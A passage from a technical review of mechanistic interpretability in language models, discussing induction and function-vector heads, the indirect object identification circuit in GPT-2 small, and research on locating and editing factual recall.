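Ablation tests in eight small open models didn't establish that the top induction head performs induction alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads in these models with prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. Removing the top induction head reduced the models' ability to complete copied sequences, but removing the MLP layer next to it did about as much damage or more. In the smallest model, the score on this task fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16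 without the MLP layer. This doesn't show that the MLP layer performs induction, because an MLP layer is much larger than one head and setting its output to zero may disturb everything after it.

### Function-vector heads and the two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which the user gives the model several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to complete a new one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents which task the examples demonstrate.

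The measurement behind this name is a form of activation patching that Todd and colleagues devised. For the task of giving opposites, it works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts like "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, wet:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert one head's average output from the first step, and measure how much the probability of "dry" rises.

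A head's function-vector score is this rise, averaged over many tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Earlier researchers who ablated induction heads therefore probably also removed heads that contribute through function vectors.

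To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. When they used Olsson and colleagues' measure instead of few-shot accuracy, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

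So the disagreement came largely from using one name for two capacities, as Gall may have done with verbal memory. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads also hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. The other two models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, so a head type's importance also depends on the architecture.

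When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, they left in place the heads that scored high on both measures, so any induction those heads performed was still available. The experiment therefore shows that large models can do few-shot tasks without their purely inductive heads, but not that they can do them without induction.

The function-vector heads also perform only part of few-shot learning. When Yin and Steinhardt added the heads' combined average output to a shuffled prompt, most models recovered most of their accuracy, so the heads carry information about the task. But in an antonym task, the rest of the model still has to work out that the opposite of "wet" is "dry". Identifying the task is one operation in a complex localization, and this experiment didn't examine the later operations.

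A name may also fit a head only at one stage of training. In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt think these heads switched from induction to a more effective mechanism. They also consider that the heads may have kept doing induction and added other behaviors, which would lower the score by spreading out their attention. They prefer the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot learning, but they present it as a conjecture.

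### Three readings of a name

Calling an attention head an "induction head" could mean that it performs induction on some inputs, that it mainly performs induction, or that it does nothing else. A few well-chosen prompts can show that a head performs induction on some inputs. To show that induction is mainly what it does, researchers have to measure the head's effects across ordinary text and calculate how much of the total effect induction accounts for. No sample of text can prove that a head does nothing else, though a single example of unrelated behavior can disprove it.

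A head may have to meet only a low standard to be named for a function, as successor heads show. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". They passed the model's early representation of "Monday" through the weights that determine what a head copies, and checked whether "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. They repeated this for numbers, months, letters and other ordered lists. They called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens, and they found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

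The calculation assumes that the head attends only to "Monday", and it tests only words that belong to an ordered list. A head could get a perfect score and still do something else on most inputs. Gould and colleagues did find that successor heads help with ordinary text that involves counting or ordering. They also call the heads polysemantic in their abstract, so they claim only that the heads do this on some inputs.

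*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger claim about head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 small. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which raises the probability of "war". The weights fit this description well. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.70% of the vocabulary.

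McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's behavior on a large sample of web text was copy suppression. They removed everything else the head did. It could pass on information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and could only lower the probability of those tokens. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect entirely:

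share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head ablated)

If ablating the head changed the predictions by 1 unit and the stripped-down head changed them by 0.25, copy suppression would explain 75%. The actual figure was 76.9%. This is good evidence that the head mainly does copy suppression. The remaining 23.1% could include other functions, and a rare behavior would hardly affect the average. McDougall and colleagues also say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

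### Heads with several behaviors

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examines all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, and looked at the ten features most closely associated with each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

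They checked one of these heads without using features. Head 10.2 helps the model copy a digit from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and complete the strings of characters at the end of web addresses. Removing it did more damage on both tasks than removing any other head in layer 10.

The 90% figure is less certain than this example. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that people judged which features were related and might have missed a general pattern connecting them. They looked at only each head's top ten features, and they say that ten related features don't prove that a head has a single function. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate of how often a head seems to do several things.

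Even heads with the same name can have partly different functions. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads and had looked redundant, but 5.1 mostly responds only when at least two tokens in a row have repeated. Its induction score rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the repeat reaches two tokens, whereas 5.5 scores about 0.7 after a single repeated token. Kissane and colleagues also took real examples of longer repeats and changed one token so that only the last token still matched. The score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

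Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found similar problems in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Earlier research had found that one head helps calculate the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the pieces of years, since the model reads 1776 as "1" and "776". The head's activations for these behaviors form separate clusters, and together the behaviors account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. Their description of the behavior with years was still incomplete. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that nothing in their earlier analysis had suggested.

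Another head in the same model shows that a successful controlled test can mislead. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one wasn't. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. A researcher with only this result might have named it an odd-one-out head. But many of the ordinary passages on which the head was active had no odd one out, and some weren't about places.

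### Whether several behaviors mean several functions

The evidence supports most of these names only as descriptions of what a head does on some inputs. There is good evidence that head 10.7 has a main function, but none of these studies shows that a head does only one thing.

In defense of the names, few researchers claimed that a head does only what its name describes. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by a test on random tokens, and reported that some of these heads also translated between languages or matched abstract patterns.

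They can also reply that one function can produce several behaviors. Before McDougall and colleagues' work, researchers had described some heads as working against the correct name in a sentence and others as working against induction, but copy suppression explains both. Translation may be a broader form of induction, in which the head finds something similar earlier in the text and promotes what followed it. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that connects rhyming line endings, such as "dream" and "gleam". It matches sounds instead of exact tokens, then copies what came next, as in ordinary induction.

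This reply is strongest when researchers can show that the behaviors share a mechanism. Otherwise they could defend any name by making it vaguer, as with the proposal that the hippocampus predicts sequences. Luger and colleagues had to decide whether a head that picks answers to multiple-choice questions, and also helps with sentiment labels and dialogue, had one function or several. The model represents "correct answer" and other kinds of relevant content with quite different features, but the head's weights map them close together. When they repeated the analysis for years in the line-width head, they found only other features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad function, but they say they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

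A head that really has several functions can still belong to a complex localization, as long as each function can be understood on its own. Attention heads are well suited to this because a head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 independent directions in the residual stream, whereas a neuron can write to only one. If the head's outputs about line width and years used different directions, later components could therefore respond differently to each.

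Luger and colleagues suggest testing this by splitting such a head into several smaller heads, one for each behavior, and checking whether together they reproduce the original's output. They haven't yet run this test. If the smaller heads did reproduce the output, the original name would be a false localization, because researchers would have treated several parts as one. If they could do so only when each one's description mentioned what the others were doing, the original head would be internally integrated.

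## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

An attention head can have a clear job within one task even if it is hard to label by itself. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how 26 heads in GPT-2 small complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. Their account is probably the clearest example of complex localization proposed for a transformer, because each group of heads performs a different step and passes its result to the next.

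"Interpretability in the Wild" uses test sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It scores the model by its logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model makes the correct name than the other name in the sentence. The average was 3.56, or about 35 times, and the model gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of sentences.

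### Following one sentence through the heads

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a record of its position to the residual stream. Induction heads add a similar record by a longer route. They attend to "went", where previous-token heads in earlier layers have recorded that the word before it was "John".
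2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy the record to the final position.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", use the record to select where to attend. It steers them away from both Johns, so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

Two more groups work at the final position, which makes seven in all:

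| Class | Heads | Where it works | What it mainly attends to | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
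| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | support for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | opposition to "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | support for "Mary", mostly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues traced the connections backwards from the prediction using path patching, a form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change reach only a chosen later component. This separates the head's direct effect on that component from effects that pass through other heads.

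They also tested their descriptions of individual groups of heads. For the name movers, they checked the weights much as Gould and colleagues later did for successor heads. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The signal from the S-inhibition heads turned out to have two parts, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues separated them by copying in these heads' outputs from sentences where one or both were wrong. The effects came close to a simple sum:

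logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it points to Mary instead of John. When both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". When only the position was reversed, the model still preferred "John", with a value of −0.99.

The position information came from the earlier heads, as the account requires. Altering it in the duplicate-token and induction heads caused a drop at least 88% as large as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". In ordinary induction, the role these heads are named for, they would instead predict "went" after the second "John".

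### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues report 1.1%, because they count each head only at the token position where it is part of the circuit. Neither figure includes the MLP layers, which they left intact. Ablating the first MLP layer reverses the model's preference, and so does ablating all the others together. The circuit therefore explains how information moves between words, but it depends on MLP processing, which Wang and colleagues left for later work.

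Faithfulness measures how well the circuit performs by itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside the circuit, apart from the MLP layers, with an average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. The circuit then reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did better, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness while lacking parts that the model would use in other conditions.

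The completeness test is meant to detect missing parts of a circuit by checking whether the circuit and the model respond similarly when the same heads are removed from both. If a model has two independent routes to an answer and researchers have found only one, removing that route disables their circuit but not the model. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the model well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they chose heads one at a time to maximize the disagreement, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The simpler circuit did about as badly. These sets usually mixed classes, for example combining two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and had no obvious interpretation.

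A circuit is minimal if it needs every head it contains. One head can mask another's contribution, so a head counts as needed if removing it changes the logit difference after some other set of heads has been removed. Every head met this criterion, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's original value.

### Backup heads and heads that oppose the right answer

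When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in the last three layers supplied the name instead. Wang and colleagues selected the eight of these heads with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. *ObserverBench* (2026), which ablates whole groups of these heads, reports the same backup behavior. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them.

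Although they share a name, the eight heads don't all behave alike. Four attend and copy much as the name movers do, two copy both names about equally, and two attend more to one of the Johns. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't be reacting to the loss of the name movers, because the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, too late to affect any head in layer 9. They must produce the same output as before, although the later layers and the final normalization may give it a different weight.

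The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the probability of "Mary" in the intact model. Removing both from the isolated circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when those predictions are wrong. McDougall and colleagues later explained head 10.7 as copy suppression.

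Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup heads don't switch on when others fail. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength and fitted a straight line to a later component's contribution:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The dose is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it favors neither answer and −1 when it favors the wrong one. A head with an "own" value of 1 and a γ of −1 would contribute nothing in the intact model, 0.5 when half the signal is gone and 1 when all of it is gone. A spare part would instead contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level.

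Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in this circuit followed such a line, and γ was negative for all seven. On this view, ablation only reveals a dependence that was active all along. However, three of the ten heads didn't fit, and this circuit was a side test. Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied a different task, in which four larger models judged statements true or false.

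### Redundancy or integration

The name movers and backup heads look redundant by the interaction measure, since the model loses little without the name movers and the simpler circuit works well without the backup heads. But the simpler circuit also lacks the negative heads, and removing those raises the score, so its performance doesn't isolate the effect of removing the backup heads. Even if the two groups are redundant, that wouldn't rule out complex localization.

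Heads in the same class aren't always redundant. With all four S-inhibition heads missing, the isolated circuit scored 0.24. Restoring one of them raised this by 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 or 0.19, depending on the head. If these increases simply added up, the circuit with all four heads would score 2.50. Wang and colleagues report a score of 2.62 for the complete circuit in the same set of measurements and 3.10 in their main test, so the heads' contributions seem to be roughly additive.

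Each head's role on the main route from the duplicate-token heads to the name movers seems intelligible without mentioning the state of the others, so this part of the circuit doesn't look integrated. The descriptions of these roles also predict that the model can fail if someone inserts "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example, because both names then appear twice and detecting duplicates no longer singles out John. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of such texts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

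Head 10.7 doesn't look integrated either, because copy suppression depends on what the model is already predicting, not on which heads produced the prediction. Head 10.7 should therefore suppress "Mary" less once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues had observed this, and found that the head's effect became slightly helpful. That would make sense if the head was now suppressing "John", though they did not establish the mechanism.

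The backup heads are harder to classify. Someone who studied the intact model would see that several of them attend to "Mary", but not that they could become the main source of the answer. Describing that role requires mentioning how much the name movers already contribute. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, this dependence on the name movers is part of how the intact model works, so the last stage of the circuit is integrated to some extent.

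This is a mild case of integration, because the dependence has a simple form and the backup heads don't change what the name movers do. It might not be integration at all. If researchers found a rule for the backup heads as short as copy suppression, the heads' response to missing name movers would follow from that rule, and they would be ordinary parts of a complex localization.

### Later tests of the circuit

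Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the 87% depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores fell when they substituted activations from a single other sentence instead of averages.

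The circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely around the average, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

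They also point out that the ablation partly determines the task. Averages over sentences with three different names still contain the information that a name should come next, so Wang and colleagues' circuit only has to select which name. If Wang and colleagues had set the other heads to zero, the circuit would also have needed the parts that lead the model to output a name at all. This is a choice about how to divide the capacity, and a different choice could have led to a different circuit.

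Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the circuit through three strict statistical tests, and it failed all of them:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half the sentences. A circuit that always reached 87% of the model's score would fail this automatically.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should have no relation to the original model's performance. It did, so some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
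- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than an irrelevant one. About 20% of the connections could go with little effect on faithfulness.

The third result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of connections and counted a head as necessary even if it mattered only after other heads were removed. A backup head can meet that standard without being needed when the other heads are intact. The circuit is also far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues found that it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and that removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

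These results count against treating the 26 heads as a complete and self-contained mechanism. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the heads on the main route perform different, intelligible operations in sequence. Tracing the position signal and testing the groups separately still support that claim. The 87% figure doesn't mean that the descriptions explain 87% of the behavior, because the faithfulness test runs the trained heads themselves, including anything they do that the descriptions leave out. Rebuilding the circuit from the descriptions, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curve detectors, would be a much harder test.

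The verdict also applies to only one trained model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six chose the right name in 98.9 to 99.8% of cases. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from a different sentence, reliably made the model give that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. At a stricter threshold, the other five each needed two or three. These counts don't show whether the other models go through the same steps with fewer heads or divide the task differently.

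## Factual recall, from knowledge neurons to many-step accounts

Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model will probably continue with "Paris". The model's weights have to supply this answer, whereas in indirect object identification the answer is already in the text. Researchers first looked for the place where a model stores such a fact. Later accounts describe several operations that together produce the answer, which makes a single storage place look less likely.

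### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks, in a version with as many MLP neurons as GPT-2 small. For a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is ___", their method works as follows:

1. Raise one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and estimate how much this adds to the probability of "Dublin".
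2. Do this for every neuron, and keep those that score more than a fifth as high as the best one.
3. Repeat with other wordings of the same fact, and keep only the neurons that most wordings share.

This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons.

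Dai and colleagues adjusted the third step until the average fell between two and five, so the number four is not a discovery. A bigger problem for a direct localization is that most of the probability remained. If the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 50%, a 29% reduction would leave about 36%. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the neurons' outgoing weights to change facts, the model gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases. The same operation on random neurons never worked. The neurons clearly contribute to recalling the facts, but something else must contribute too.

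### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, assigned facts to whole MLP layers. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a damaged input:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
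3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation restored, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

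Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which later attention heads carry to the end of the prompt. This account includes a copying step but still assigns storing facts to one kind of component, working at one token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

They tested this by editing facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP layer's second weight matrix as a memory that returns one vector, the value, when it receives another, the key. The lemon and lime network from the discussion of connectionism works the same way. Suppose an editor wants lemon, whose key is (1, 1), to give (6, 0) instead of (4, 2). For keys that are orthogonal, as these are, the rule is

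change in each weight = (new output − old output) × key entry / (sum of squared key entries).

The two weights into output 1 each rise by 2 × 1/2 = 1, from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2. The two weights into output 2 each fall by 1, from 4 and −2 to 3 and −3. Lemon now gives (6, 0), and lime still gives (2, 6). ROME also corrects for overlapping keys and searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer.

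All four weights changed in this example, so a clean edit doesn't show that a fact had its own place within the matrix.

ROME worked far better than rewriting knowledge neurons. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, after rounding, compared with 28.7% for editing through knowledge neurons and 22.2% for the unedited model. ROME's figure for rephrased prompts was 96.4%. When an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan didn't change. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location doesn't change the model's answer about which landmark is in Seattle, and changing that answer takes a second edit.

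### Whether tracing shows where to edit

On average, edits generalized best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the tracing results. But the averages can agree even if tracing provides no useful information about a particular fact, so *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results fact by fact.

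They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, already knew. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, and measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. Then they calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict:

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
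| Tracing effect for that fact at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing result added 0.1 percentage points. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects.

The 94.7% probably exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also used other measures of success and other tasks, such as strengthening a fact or erasing it. Across all their tasks and editing methods, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence because one would expect a fact's location to matter most for erasing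 it.

These results refute the assumption that a layer with a strong tracing effect is the best one to edit. A successful edit is also poor evidence for a localization, because edits succeed in so many layers. The results don't show that tracing misidentifies which activations carry information about a fact, and Hase and colleagues still credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. The results are also consistent with the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, since edits should then work in many layers. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

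An edit can also succeed without removing the original fact, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose several layers together add 3 to the score for "Paris", and an edit to another layer adds 10 to the score for "Rome". The model will answer "Rome", even though the other layers still add 3 to the score for "Paris".

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports evidence of this in models edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its edits over several layers. Adding a prefix to the prompt brought back answers from before the edit, and those answers regained support at about the same stage of the computation as in the unedited model. If an edit had erased the only copy of a fact, a prompt could restore it only by supplying the answer. But the prefix also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models from 21.1% to 50.9%, so it may simply help models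 recall facts. The paper doesn't claim to establish a causal mechanism.

Edits also generalize less than the early scores suggest. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues in which edits that worked on the original prompt could become less reliable when the model answered natural questions, wrote freely or was edited many times in a row.

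### Recall in steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how models retrieve facts instead of where they store them. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token, "Tower", with many attributes, such as "France", "iron" and "Paris".
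2. Information about the relation, which here is location, reaches the final token.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract one attribute, "Paris", from the subject's vector.

To test the first step, they listed the 50 tokens that the subject's vector most strongly suggested and measured what share of them appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Canceling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced it by about 88%, while canceling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

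They tested the order of the other steps by preventing the final token from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking the relation had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer promoted the answer more than any other token. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates.

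This is a complex localization, like the fermentation sequence of 1914. It places some of the knowledge in attention heads as well as MLP layers. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's own weights connected the subject to the answer. The account is incomplete, since almost a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention.

### Recall as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the selection in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, happens by addition. Their prompts included "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Here is how the addition works, with invented scores:

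| | France | Paris | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **2** |

Subject heads attend to "The Eiffel Tower" and promote its attributes. Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is. MLP layers at the final token also promote many countries, and mixed heads (left out of the table) combine the roles of subject and relation heads. The model outputs "France" because it is the only candidate promoted both as an attribute of the Eiffel Tower and as a country.

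The best evidence for this account is that subject heads promote attributes even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". A head that used the relation to select the right attribute, as in Geva and colleagues' third step, shouldn't do this. Both accounts can be partly right, because some heads may select attributes by relation while others promote the same attributes regardless of it.

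Additive parts can look like a chain if the experimenter only counts right answers. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, so the model correctly classifies it as divisible. Removing either circuit alone lowers the score to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong. The effects of the two removals on the score add up, with zero interaction, but an experimenter who only counts right answers sees the same failure whether one circuit is removed or both.

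This last stage of recall is also a complex localization, because a researcher can describe subject heads and relation heads separately. Their outputs add up, but the stage isn't aggregative because a relation head can't replace a subject head. The evidence comes from a small handwritten dataset. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Inside the lookup

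Neither account explains how the early MLP layers get from a name to its attributes. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out, again in Pythia-2.8b, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For a two-token name like "Michael Jordan", the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers, with about 10,000 neurons each, then produce a vector from which a linear test can identify the sport. To simplify the problem, they removed nearly everything else, and the five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

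They tested two ideas about what happens inside these layers. In the simpler one, individual neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" with "Jordan" and directly promote the athlete's sport as the answer. But the neurons that directly affected the sport relied on combinations that earlier neurons had computed.

The other idea was that the first few layers give each name an arbitrary code, and the later ones look up the sport for that code. If the codes were arbitrary, a linear test trained on some athletes would do no better than chance on others until the lookup began. Instead, its accuracy on new athletes improved throughout the supposed coding layers. There may be some coding and some lookup, but the layers don't divide cleanly into the two.

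Nanda and colleagues gave up after six or seven person-months of full-time work. In their view, memorized facts have too little structure. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball, so training is unlikely to produce reusable intermediate steps. In indirect object identification, by contrast, one procedure works for any pair of names. They recommended treating the lookup as a black box and studying the vectors it produces. They didn't claim to have proved that the lookup has no interpretable parts, and they acknowledged that 1,500 facts are few for so many neurons.

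On this evidence, the lookup is closest to a network without functional decomposition. The five layers together perform a recognizable operation, but nobody has found a smaller part that performs a recognizable step of it. A system can therefore be a complex localization at one level even if one of its parts is hard to divide further.

Newer work suggests that this may not hold for every name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched for neurons that respond to the same person or thing across questions about different attributes. For some names, a few neurons in early layers gave access to the facts the model had stored about them. Not every name had such neurons, and they may not be the only mechanism. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia et al., 2025) describes the mechanisms of fact storage as still unclear, and constructs MLPs that store chosen facts instead of analyzing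 trained ones.

### Reconstituting the phenomenon

When attempts to localize something fail, researchers sometimes have to redescribe what they are trying to explain. Bechtel and Richardson call this reconstituting the phenomenon and illustrate it with an example from genetics. Early geneticists connected genes with visible traits, such as the eye color of a fruit fly. But many genes affect eye color, and one gene can affect several traits. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum used X-rays to produce mutant molds that could grow only when given a particular vitamin. Each mutation seemed to block one chemical reaction, which suggested that a gene controls an enzyme. Geneticists then had to explain how genes specify enzymes, and they came to see eye color as an indirect result of many such reactions.

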